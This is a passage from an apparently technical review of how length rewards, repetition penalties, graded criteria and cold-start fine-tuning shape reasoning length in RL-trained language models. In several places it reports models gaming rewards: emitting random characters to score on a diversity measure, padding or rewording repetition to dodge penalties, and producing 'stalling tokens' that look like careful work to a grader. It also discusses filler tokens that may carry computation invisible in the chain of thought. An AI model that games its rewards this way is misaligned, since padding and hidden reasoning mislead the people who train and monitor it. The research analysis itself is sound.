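Copying does not raise the net reward under the cosine reward or LIE, but it still does under the Phi-4 reward. It stops doing so under the Phi-4 reward once every response in a group is wrong and longer than 3,702 tokens. Repetition is then the only source of difference between the responses' rewards, so GRPO magnifies the repetition penalty just as it magnifies small length rewards. Under LIE, a model can write the same passage ten times without penalty. Exceeding ten triggers a penalty, but further copies do not increase it.

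None of these penalties detects reworded repetition. Changing one token in every 40 of a copied passage is enough to avoid the penalty in *Demystifying*. Checking for shorter repeated sequences makes a penalty harder to avoid but causes more false alarms. When Wang and colleagues tried sequences of six tokens, their measure often flagged ordinary mathematical formatting. With 15 tokens, it missed chains that kept repeating the same idea.

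Wang and colleagues also varied the number of appearances that LIE allows. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 52.7% with a threshold of ten and 51.5% with a threshold of six or 15, compared with 49.9% without LIE. They suggest that a threshold of six penalised normal restatements and a threshold of 15 let too much padding through. This is plausible, but a difference of 1.2 points could also be variation between runs. Halving the penalty left accuracy almost unchanged and made responses longer.

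### Separating length from variety

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with each of LIE's two terms alone. The length term alone caused the runaway length and repetition described earlier, but the *number* of distinct sequences still rose and accuracy improved. With only the redundancy term, the share of distinct sequences stayed high but responses remained short. Using both terms gave the highest and most stable accuracy.

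This is the best evidence that a repetition penalty makes a length incentive more useful. It also shows that a response can benefit from being longer even when it contains a lot of padding. If a chain grows from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens and the share of distinct sequences falls from 95% to 60%, the number of distinct sequences still rises from about 2,850 to 4,800, and some of the new text may be useful.

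To increase variety, Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the number of distinct sequences directly. The number rose sharply at first, but the model then learned to write random strings of characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and its accuracy dropped significantly. Random text scores close to the maximum because it almost never repeats itself.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the n-gram measure. A low share of distinct sequences is good evidence of verbatim repetition, but text can have a high share without containing good reasoning. LIE avoids rewarding random text for its variety, because it only penalises sequences that appear more than ten times. However, a model can still use random text to reach the target length on a question it cannot solve.

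### Grading the reasoning

Needless re-checking is hard to detect without understanding the text, so some researchers use another model to grade the reasoning. Yu and colleagues did this for their audio model. For each training question, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the sound clip and had it write yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reasoning relies on what can be heard in the clip. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

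At each training step, Gemini compares the eight responses to a question and proposes new criteria, some of which describe flaws. It drops any criterion that all eight responses pass or all eight fail, since it would not affect their advantages. If one response in a group checks the same fact three times and another checks it once, a new criterion could penalise the repetition even when the wording differs, which an n-gram penalty cannot do.

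But a longer response has more chances to satisfy the criteria. Yu and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this with redundant, circular or invented reasoning, and they added a brevity penalty to counteract it. If the criteria have a total weight of $\gamma$ in the reward and the brevity penalty has a weight of $\delta$ and a reference length of $L$, then writing $n$ more tokens to satisfy a criterion of weight $w$ is worthwhile whenever

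$$\gamma w > \frac{\delta n}{L}$$

The brevity penalty therefore penalises a useful check as heavily per token as padding. Without it, responses grew uncontrollably long, as the section on length rewards described, so the criteria alone did not prevent padding. The criteria also cannot penalise a habit that all eight responses share, because Gemini drops any criterion that does not distinguish between the responses.

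Graders can also be biased towards length. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which process reward models gave longer reasoning steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. They also report that models rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning sometimes produce "stalling tokens", repetitive thoughts or useless loops of self-correction that look like careful work. A grader that accepts these would reinforce the padding that is hardest to detect by other means.

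### Can empty tokens carry hidden computation?

Padding may be useful even if it is meaningless, because a language model performs computation at every token and later tokens can draw on the intermediate results. A row of dots might therefore help a model solve a problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small models could learn to do this on artificial problems, but only with training designed for the purpose.

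More recent models can benefit from filler tokens without being trained to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an early test in which replacing the chain of thought with dots did not help commercial models, and later tests by Greenblatt in which fillers did help. Adding 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) inserted 16 to 8,192 filler tokens near the point where the model answers, and also found that models could benefit without training.

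The effect of filler on accuracy depends heavily on the kind of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B with four-digit multiplication. In one setting, where the model was already right 90.6% of the time, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero. The paper attributes some of these effects to a change in how the model responds to the task, not to hidden computation.

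Fillers did not match a normal chain of thought in that study, probably because the model cannot use them to write down an intermediate result and build on it. Filler text, such as a row of dots, is fixed in advance, whereas in a normal chain of thought the model can write "37 × 24 = 888" and use 888 in the next step.

These experiments only weakly support rewarding padding. They mostly compare fillers with answering at once, but a model that pads usually already has thousands of tokens of reasoning, which give it plenty of room for hidden computation. *Reading Between the Dots* also found that the benefit of fillers levels off as they get longer, and that accuracy declines when they are very long.

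Hidden computation might still explain part of the accuracy gain that Wang and colleagues saw with the length term alone. Researchers could test this by extending the deletion test to compare accuracy with the original chain, the chain with its repetitive passages deleted, and the chain with each token in those passages replaced by a dot. If deletion made no difference, the passages were padding. If deletion lowered accuracy and the dots restored it, the passages helped by allowing more computation, not through their content.

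## Which questions benefit from longer reasoning

A length incentive is worth the risk of padding only if longer chains cause better answers. Comparing long responses with short ones does not show whether longer chains help, because models both write longer chains and make more errors on hard questions. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), for example, responses from models based on Qwen3-8B grew longer as the problems got harder.

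Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time in about 1,000 tokens, and a hard one right 20% of the time in about 10,000. If a researcher pools the responses, the long ones are right far less often, even if length has no effect on accuracy for either question.

### Comparing responses to the same question

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) removed this effect by sampling 16 responses per question from ten models and subtracting each question's average length and accuracy. A 12,000-token response to the hard question above then counts as 2,000 tokens longer than average. For most models, shorter responses were still more often correct on both competition mathematics and graduate-level science, most clearly on the harder mathematics problems. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025)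 found that picking the shortest of several responses to a question, instead of a random one, raised average accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points.

These comparisons control for question difficulty but not for how each attempt went. A model that makes an early mistake may write thousands of extra tokens trying to recover, in which case the mistake caused the length. Picking the shortest of several responses would then improve accuracy, but forcing the model to stop early might not.

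Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared only responses that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on each question and paired a shorter response with one at least 1.5 times as long, using a language model to judge whether the plans matched. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, but in the same-plan pairs the correlation almost disappeared. On MATH, the longer responses were 0.5 percentage points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

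When the longer response did win, its extra text was more likely to contain checking, such as substituting an answer back into the problem. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference. In a separate test on six models, Wang and Reid padded concise chains with fluent text that contained no reasoning. On every model, the padded chains scored 2 to 25 points lower than real reasoning of similar length. But holding the plan fixed excludes cases where a longer chain helps because the model tries a second plan. The study is therefore good evidence against rewarding wordiness, but provides little evidence about rewarding exploration.

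Feng and colleagues tested exploration more directly by editing chains. They took 80 wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each off after a failed attempt, and had the model continue from there eight times, then repeated this with the failed attempt deleted. Deleting the last failed attempt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 16.5% to 27.3%. A failed attempt therefore seems to mislead a model even after it has backtracked. The effect is probably smaller for responses in general, because these had all ended in a wrong answer, so their failed attempts were more likely than most to have misled the model.

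### Sixty-four responses per question

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, investigated which questions are sensitive to response length. They sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. They classed a question as hard for a model if at most 25% of that model's responses were correct, easy if more than 75% were, and partially solvable otherwise. They measured each response's length in standard deviations from the average length of correct responses to the same question. If correct responses average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 800, a response of 4,600 tokens is at +2.

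On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of correct responses, and was lower for responses shorter or longer than that. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high, with a slight drop for the longest responses. On hard questions, it was low at every length. Three other models, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, showed broadly similar patterns, though less clearly in some cases.

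The sensitive group, the partially solvable problems, contained only 36 of the 500 MATH problems for the 1.7B model, 20 for the 4B model and 23 for the 8B model. These figures follow from the counts that He and colleagues give for the other two groups. These curves are therefore based on few questions, though a harder test would contain more partially solvable ones.

The peak also does not prove that changing a response's length would change its accuracy. Correct responses cluster around zero on this scale by definition, so accuracy will peak near zero whenever wrong responses vary more in length. For example, if half the responses are wrong, and the lengths of wrong responses follow a bell curve centred at +1 and twice as wide as the curve for correct responses, accuracy peaks at −0.33, slightly below the average length of correct responses. The peak would be there regardless of whether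 length caused the errors or resulted from them.

The flat line for hard questions needs the most careful interpretation, since a short-chain penalty is meant to help with these questions. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 4% would barely show on the chart, but it would give reinforcement learning four times as many successes to learn from. The experiment also covers only chain lengths that the models already produce. Qwen3 models write long chains by default, so we cannot infer from the result whether a model that always stops after 500 tokens would benefit from 5,000.

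### Training with mirrored length rewards

To see what length does when training changes it, He and colleagues trained the three models on MATH with two opposite rewards:

$$R_{\text{long}} = y + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad R_{\text{short}} = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the response length, and $L_{\max}$ is 6,144 tokens. Training used GRPO with 16 responses per question.

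Under the long reward, all three models quickly approached the maximum length. The share of responses with a readable final answer fell to about 35% for the 1.7B model and 40% for the 8B model, while accuracy among those responses hardly changed. Chen and colleagues' experiment with a similar reward left open whether the responses that still finish get better or worse. Here they seem to do neither, although responses to easier questions are probably more likely to finish, which could hide a decline.

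Much of the later growth was repetition. He and colleagues found that the share of sentences containing phrases typical of circular reasoning was higher on average in steps 31–45 than in steps 1–15. In one example, the model had to compare the length of a 19-by-11-foot room with its perimeter. It found a perimeter of 60 feet, wrote "Wait", and repeated the calculation. The researchers had chosen the phrases by reading responses from the unstable stage of training, which makes an increase easier to find, but the examples do contain repetition.

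The short reward had different effects at each size:

- Qwen3-1.7B wrote gradually shorter responses until about step 35, when length collapsed. Accuracy then fell substantially, even among responses that gave an answer.
- Qwen3-4B also wrote shorter responses at first, but its average length later rose again. Correct responses kept getting shorter while wrong ones grew, and fewer responses reached an answer.
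- Qwen3-8B became steadily more concise and stayed accurate, with only a small rebound in length.

It is odd that the 4B model's wrong responses grew longer, because this lowered its reward. A wrong response scores almost 0 if it is very short and −1 if it fills the window. He and colleagues conjecture that prolonged pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, leaving incoherent text that did not end. Their loss also divides by response length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong response and may have let the long responses persist.

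They also compared accuracy on each question before and after training. Under the short reward, responses to many questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time became shorter and more accurate, most clearly for the 4B model. Under the long reward, accuracy on such questions rose in some cases and fell in others. Results on hard and easy questions changed little under either reward. However, both rewards also favour correct answers, which would improve accuracy by itself, and accuracy can change most on partially solvable questions. The comparison should have included a model trained on correctness alone.

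Another experiment suggests that pressure to be brief is riskiest on hard questions. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a reward of 1 for correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. When they used only questions that the model solved at most half the time, response length collapsed and accuracy dropped sharply. With only the easier questions, training was stable, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about as good as with the full set. They attribute the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers, but under this reward a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. A more likely cause is that a correct answer within the limit gets a very large advantage when such answers are rare in its group, while a longer correct answer scores the same as a wrong one.

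### CARE: choosing the sign of the length term

He and colleagues propose a method called CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), which decides separately for each question whether to favour longer or shorter responses. It sorts the sampled responses by length, splits them into a shorter and a longer half, and compares the two halves' accuracy, $\bar{y}_S$ and $\bar{y}_L$:

$$R = y + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad d = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \bar{y}_L > \bar{y}_S \\ 0 & \text{if } \bar{y}_L = \bar{y}_S \\ -1 & \text{if } \bar{y}_L < \bar{y}_S \end{cases}$$

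Suppose the model writes eight responses, and three of the four longer ones are correct but only one of the four shorter ones is. The longer half is more accurate (75% against 25%), so $d$ is +1. A correct response of 4,000 tokens scores 1 + 4,000/6,144 = 1.65, and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens scores 0.16. The table gives the resulting advantages.

| Length in tokens | Answer | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, CARE |
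|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.36 |
| 1,500 | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.22 |
| 2,000 | Correct | +1.00 | +0.63 |
| 2,500 | Wrong | −1.00 | −0.94 |
| 3,000 | Correct | +1.00 | +0.91 |
| 3,500 | Correct | +1.00 | +1.05 |
| 4,000 | Correct | +1.00 | +1.19 |
| 5,000 | Wrong | −1.00 | −0.25 |

If all the responses are right or all are wrong, the two halves are equally accurate and $d$ is 0, so CARE makes no update from that group. This is an advantage over the length rewards described earlier, which encourage padding in those groups.

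The sign is noisy, though. If length were unrelated to accuracy, a question with four correct responses out of 16 would still get a non-zero sign 57% of the time. He and colleagues checked the signal's stability by recomputing it from random subsets of eight responses. When the full group had a non-zero sign, the subset had the same sign about 74% of the time, but this overstates the signal's stability because the subset came from the same 16 responses.

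A single error can also make the reward penalise correct answers. Suppose that, of 16 responses, seven are correct with 1,000 tokens each, eight are correct with 3,000, and one is wrong with 800. The longer half is slightly more accurate, so $d$ is +1, and the seven short correct responses get an advantage of −0.30.

For the main comparison, He and colleagues trained each model on MATH and tested it on the 2025 and 2026 AIME, the 2026 HMMT (a harder student competition) and 500 MATH problems. Of the two rival methods, ALP penalises length more on questions the model usually gets right, and DAST sets a token budget based on each question's difficulty. The table shows average accuracy, with average tokens per response in brackets.

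| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% (11,586) | 52.7% (11,078) | 52.9% (11,200) |
| Correctness reward | 41.2% (9,049) | 54.8% (7,767) | 58.6% (8,371) |
| ALP | 42.3% (9,862) | 54.9% (7,389) | 58.8% (8,292) |
| DAST | 38.6% (11,938) | 44.1% (11,811) | 57.0% (9,350) |
| CARE | 43.8% (8,154) | 57.4% (6,907) | 59.6% (7,707) |

The savings in tokens are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. He and colleagues also ran the evaluation with three random seeds, and CARE's average lead over the correctness reward fell from 2.6 to 1.7 percentage points for the 1.7B model, from 2.6 to 0.7 for the 4B model and from 1.0 to 0.6 for the 8B model. The seeds changed only the sampling of test answers, so differences between training runs could add more noise.

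CARE also produced shorter responses than the correctness reward did at every model size. In these models it was mainly a better way to cut length, and it has not been tested on models that start with short, shallow chains. All its tests were on mathematics.

### Accuracy peaks, but the most common answer keeps improving

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, varied length through training instead of sorting responses afterwards. They trained three small models with brevity penalties of different kinds and strengths, producing versions of each model that differed mainly in response length. Accuracy usually rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens. Trained without a brevity penalty, it averaged over 12,000 tokens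 and scored only 19.5%. Programming tests showed the same pattern.

The harder 2025 AIME was an exception for two of the three models. As responses lengthened, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.3% to 21.5% and Qwen3-1.7B from 27.4% to 35.6%. Neither model's accuracy peaked within the range tested. The best length therefore differs between two tests of the same kind, even for the same model.

Nohara and colleagues explain the peak by looking at the most common answer to each question, which they call the mode. Longer reasoning made the mode correct on more questions, but it also scattered individual responses more widely around it. A simplified example with two questions illustrates how average accuracy can fall while the mode improves:

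| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average accuracy | Questions with correct mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter chains | 90% correct | 20% correct, 50% give the same wrong answer | 55% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer chains | 60% correct | 40% correct, the rest scattered | 50% | 2 of 2 |

The paper measures scatter as *mode leakage*, the average share of responses that differ from the mode. In the example it rises from 30% to 50%. In three of the four cases the paper examines most closely, leakage was also high for the shortest responses, because the model had not settled on any answer. The longer chains would be better, though expensive, for a user who takes a majority vote over many responses, but worse for a user who asks once.

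This account describes how accuracy falls but not why long chains scatter. One possible reason is that some never end. Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit at test time from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, saw the same peak, and concluded that truncation is not the main cause. But about as many responses ran past the new limit as the old one, so although the old limit was not merely too tight, endless loops could still account for some of the lost accuracy. They also repeated the comparison with equal computing time. Versions with very short responses still did worse, so too little training alone does not explain their lower accuracy.

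### A formula for the best number of steps

Error accumulation is another possible cause. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, model a chain as $N$ steps that together carry out $T$ operations, such as the additions in a long sum. More steps make each one easier, but every step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct final answer is

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

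The first factor is the chance of choosing the right next sub-problem, where $C$ represents the hardest task the model has trained on. The second is the chance of solving it, which rises with the model's capability $M$ and the number of steps. $\alpha$ is a constant.

With $T = 10$, $M = 20$, $C = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1$, accuracy is 49.5% with one step, 56.3% with four, 54.2% with ten and 36.6% with 50. Doubling the number of operations in the task ($T$) raises the best number of steps from four to six, while doubling the model's capability ($M$) instead lowers it to two. When $T$ is much smaller than $C$, the best number is roughly $\sqrt{TC/2}/M$, so it grows with the square root of difficulty and is inversely proportional to capability.

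Wu and colleagues tested the idea with small GPT-2 models that added up lists of numbers. A control token set how many operations went into each step, so they could vary the length of the reasoning while keeping the problem the same. That control makes this the cleanest causal test here, although the task is artificial. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. When they trained the model with PPO, using a correctness reward and no length term, it shifted towards five steps.

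Qwen2.5 models showed similar trends on hard MATH problems, where the best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5B model to 4 for the 72B model. These figures are less reliable because each question had 60 solutions spread over many lengths, so a few lucky answers may have made one length look best.

The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected, so it leaves out the main reason to want longer chains. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each with a 3% chance of error, so that it succeeds 54% of the time. Adding a check after every step doubles the chain's length, but if the checks fix four fifths of the errors, success rises to 89%. Whether extra steps help depends on whether they fix errors or only add chances to make them, which fits Wang and Reid's finding about checking.

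*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a different source of error, in which later steps are less reliable because the model's attention to earlier results weakens as the chain grows. The researchers fit an error rate that rises by about 0.1 percentage points per step. With a starting rate near 1.9%, this gives success rates of 78% after ten steps and 35% after 30, close to the 78% and 34% they measured for GPT-4o on permutation puzzles. Fine-tuning on traces of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 points, which suggests that choosing a better length would not solve this problem. The claim covers only tasks that require tracking an exact state. The deeper puzzles were also harder, so length alone does not explain the decline.

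### What this means for a fixed minimum length

If the best length varies by question and by model, no single minimum length suits every case. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that each question has its own token threshold, below which the model fails. A minimum of 2,000 tokens is too low to help with a question that needs 6,000, and it adds 1,800 unnecessary tokens to one that needs 200.

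However, the formula above suggests that a low minimum does little harm. In the example where four steps are best, using one step lowers accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, while using eight lowers it by only 1.2. A minimum slightly above the best length therefore does less harm than letting the model stop much too early. But a minimum of 50 steps would lower accuracy by almost 20 points. As training makes the model more capable, its best length falls, so a minimum that was reasonable at the start can become too high.

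A minimum also avoids the runaway growth that uncapped length rewards caused in the experiments described earlier. In the same example, even an extra 0.01 points per step would cause this growth, since no additional step lowers accuracy by as much as 0.01.

LIE avoids part of the problem by penalising only wrong answers and basing the target length for each question on the starting model's own length. But such a penalty has the most influence when every response in a group is wrong, and on those questions He and colleagues found no benefit from length within the range the models already wrote. A developer who uses the penalty there is assuming that solutions exist at lengths the model has not yet tried.

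## Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning

A length incentive encourages a model to find longer chains that work, but a model that rarely writes long chains is unlikely to find one that does. A cold start avoids this problem by first fine-tuning the model on long chains that reach the right answer, so that it writes them routinely by the time reinforcement learning starts.

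### What examples can teach and rewards cannot

For one question, the average update in reinforcement learning is roughly

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of writing response $y$, $A(y)$ is the advantage of that response, and $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, an excellent response that the model almost never writes has almost no effect. Supervised fine-tuning on an example response $y^*$ moves the weights along $\nabla \log \pi(y^*)$ without that factor, so the model can learn from an example it would never have written itself.

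Suppose a model checks its answer in one response out of 100,000. A training run that samples eight responses to each of 6,000 questions produces 48,000 responses, and there is a 62% chance that none contains a check. Fine-tuning for one pass over 1,000 traces that all contain checks gives the model 1,000 examples of checking.

A cold start also increases the number of questions that produce a training signal. With eight responses per question, a model that is right 1% of the time gets a mixture of right and wrong answers in only 8% of groups. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 20%, the share of mixed groups rises to 83%. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report from the online retailer Shopee on training a very large reasoning model, describes the same waste early in training, when the model is too weak to get any response right. Sampling more responses per question reduced the share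 of uninformative groups by 17%, but takes more computing time.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which the base model, given many attempts per problem, solved as many problems as the trained one, which suggests that training had only made existing solutions more frequent. They also cite work in which trained models found solutions that the base model never produced. The case for a cold start depends on a weaker claim, that each update can strengthen only what the model has just sampled. What it samples can still change over a long run, which is how DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write long chains without any examples.

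### Building a cold start

Abdin and colleagues began by choosing "teachable" problems at the edge of what Phi-4 could already do. When a question had no verified answer, they used a strong model's most common answer and measured how often a weaker model agreed with it. They kept questions on which the weaker model had clear room to improve, and gave priority to those that needed several steps of reasoning rather than recall.

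The developer then needs traces, and the simplest source is a stronger model. For *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer 20,000 mathematics problems. For the model described in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance instead had experts produce a few dozen good long chains through careful prompts and conversations with an internal model. It then fine-tuned a model on these chains and used that model to generate many more. The final training set had 400,000 examples, 300,000 of them for problems with checkable answers.

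The third step is filtering. Pang and colleagues kept the 10,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly. But a correct answer does not guarantee a good trace, because a model can repeat itself at length and still finish correctly. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search within images, removed 700 of 6,757 traces because they were dominated by repeated sentences or phrases about recovering from errors. The model learned such patterns during fine-tuning and fell into endless loops when it wrote its own responses. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to pad its reasoning before any reward encourages it.

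The developer then fine-tunes the model and decides when to stop, but the training loss is a poor guide to when that should be. In *HaPRL*, versions of the model with a lower loss often got stuck in loops, so the researchers chose a version by sampling responses to 20 prompts outside the training set. They looked at how many responses gave an answer, how many ran too long, and their average length. Abdin and colleagues similarly found that higher learning rates reduced the loss while scores on other tests levelled off or fell.

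Reinforcement learning starts from the chosen version, and some developers later reuse its results. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), a good cold start needs varied reasoning patterns and a stable format. LongCat's Chinese developer uses responses sampled during reinforcement learning to help vary the reasoning patterns in further cold-start data. The developer also removes wrong or redundant actions from the traces and shortens the early steps of very long ones so that the later steps fit.

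### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek had no stronger teacher for R1, so it sampled several responses from R1-Zero to each of thousands of prompts. It kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and dropped those with repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this data for two or three passes. It also wrote brief traces for sums such as 1 + 1, so that this fine-tuning would not teach the model to write at length on everything.

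*DeepSeek-R1* gives user experience as the main motive for this step. R1-Zero mixed languages and tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas users preferred reasoning in the first person. DeepSeek warns that this preferred style may also lead users to trust the model too much. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an earlier version of the report also cited better performance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that DeepSeek wanted to avoid instability early in reinforcement learning. R1-Zero already reasoned at length, so short chains were not the problem.

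The table shows R1 at successive stages of training. The last column shows it after a second round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
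| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the weaker mathematics to the small cold-start set. The first round of reinforcement learning closed much of that gap, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on GPQA.

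Comparing R1 with R1-Zero is not a fair test of whether a cold start improves reasoning, because their training differed in other ways. R1-Zero trained for 101,000 GPU hours and R1 for 41,000. R1-Zero's responses could eventually reach 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first round. R1's training also rewarded keeping to one language, and this reward slightly lowered performance in a separate experiment.

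R1-Zero's success without a cold start may not carry over to other models. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It had therefore probably been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

### Long traces against short ones

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* tests more directly whether the length of the traces matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two teacher models' correct solutions to the same 7,500 MATH questions. QwQ-32B-Preview supplied long traces, with branching and error correction, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct supplied short ones. The researchers enlarged the training set by sampling up to 256 solutions per question.

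With long traces, accuracy on 500 MATH test problems passed 70% and was still rising at 3.5 billion tokens of training data. With short traces, it stayed below 55%. Increasing the short-trace data from about 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 percentage points, so more short examples probably would not have closed the gap.

The researchers then trained both kinds of model with the same reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by over 3 points in the models fine-tuned on long traces and hardly at all in the others.

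This result also bears on the first remedy, because this stage used the cosine reward, which penalises short wrong answers, along with a repetition penalty. The models that had learned from short traces had a strong incentive to write more but still hardly improved, so in this experiment a length incentive could not replace examples of long reasoning. The run was fairly small, with four responses per question and four passes over the questions, and a longer one might have done better.

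The comparison does not isolate length, because the teachers differ in other ways. QwQ's traces contain attempts, checks and corrections that the shorter solutions mostly lack, and a model could benefit from these rather than from the extra tokens. (The same paper found that traces from a model that had learned to reason at length worked better than long traces assembled from separate prompts, as the next section discusses.) A cleaner test would shorten QwQ's traces while keeping their corrections, or pad the shorter solutions.

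### Five thousand traces against fifty thousand

Chen and colleagues warn about fine-tuning on poor traces. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the two cold starts mentioned earlier. One used hard problems with about 5,000 traces synthesised to include patterns such as reflection and verification. The other used about 50,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, selected for correctness and suitable length. The table gives accuracy before any reinforcement learning, with average tokens per response in brackets. LiveAoPS is a set of problems from an online mathematics forum.

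| Fine-tuning data | MATH | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH | LiveAoPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% (630) | 3.3% (2,202) | 19.0% (1,430) | 17.3% (1,601) |
| 5,000 synthesised traces | 19.7% (1,151) | 6.7% (2,254) | 5.8% (1,917) | 10.2% (2,764) |
| 50,000 distilled traces | 82.9% (5,078) | 33.3% (15,507) | 38.4% (9,380) | 49.5% (9,057) |

Fine-tuning on the synthesised traces made the model's reasoning longer but not better. On MATH, the model wrote 83% more but solved fewer than half as many problems. The small rise in its AIME score is about one problem out of 30.

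Chen and colleagues blame the simple methods used to build the synthesised traces. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ tenfold in size and cover different problems, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of trace quality from that of quantity. Training on 5,000 of the distilled traces would have helped.

In another experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues took a 32B model that already reasoned at length and taught it to run code while solving problems. They used either 800 traces from DeepSeek-R1 or 3,000 traces made by inserting suggestions to use code into the model's own responses. The smaller set gave much higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME (81.7% against 72.1%), but slightly lower accuracy on the 2025 AIME (64.2% against 65.0%) and the HMMT competition (45.4% against 47.5%). A better source of traces can therefore make up for a smaller set, at least in a model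 that already reasons at length.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure and quality of traces matter more than their number, and that adding data can lower performance. *Demystifying*, by contrast, found steady gains from long traces, but every trace it added came from the same capable teacher and had a correct answer. More data of that kind can help even if more data of mixed quality does not.

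After reinforcement learning, the gap between Chen and colleagues' two models narrowed, though the one that began with synthesised traces needed more training steps to reach comparable results. A poor cold start can thus slow training without doing permanent damage. Reinforcement learning alone can struggle to match a good one. Without a cold start, Qwen2.5-7B had trouble passing 30% on the 2024 AIME even after several hundred steps, while fine-tuning on the distilled traces immediately took it to 33.3%. STILL-3-Zero-32B passed 30% without a cold start, so larger base models may need the examples less.

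### Why Phi-4-reasoning's responses got shorter

Abdin and colleagues relied much more heavily on fine-tuning. They trained Phi-4 on over 1.4 million prompts with responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. The data contained 8.3 billion distinct tokens, or about 5,900 per example, and covered mathematics, programming, other technical subjects and safety. Training ran for about 16,000 steps and went through the reasoning data roughly twice.

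The choice of teacher affected length as well as accuracy. At medium effort, o3-mini was about as good a teacher as DeepSeek-R1 and used fewer tokens. At high effort it was a better teacher, but its traces were longer, so Abdin and colleagues doubled Phi-4's context window to 32,000 tokens.

Phi-4 learned to put its reasoning in a separate section very early in training. After that, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME and GPQA rose while its average response got slightly shorter. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to use its tokens more efficiently as its reasoning improved.

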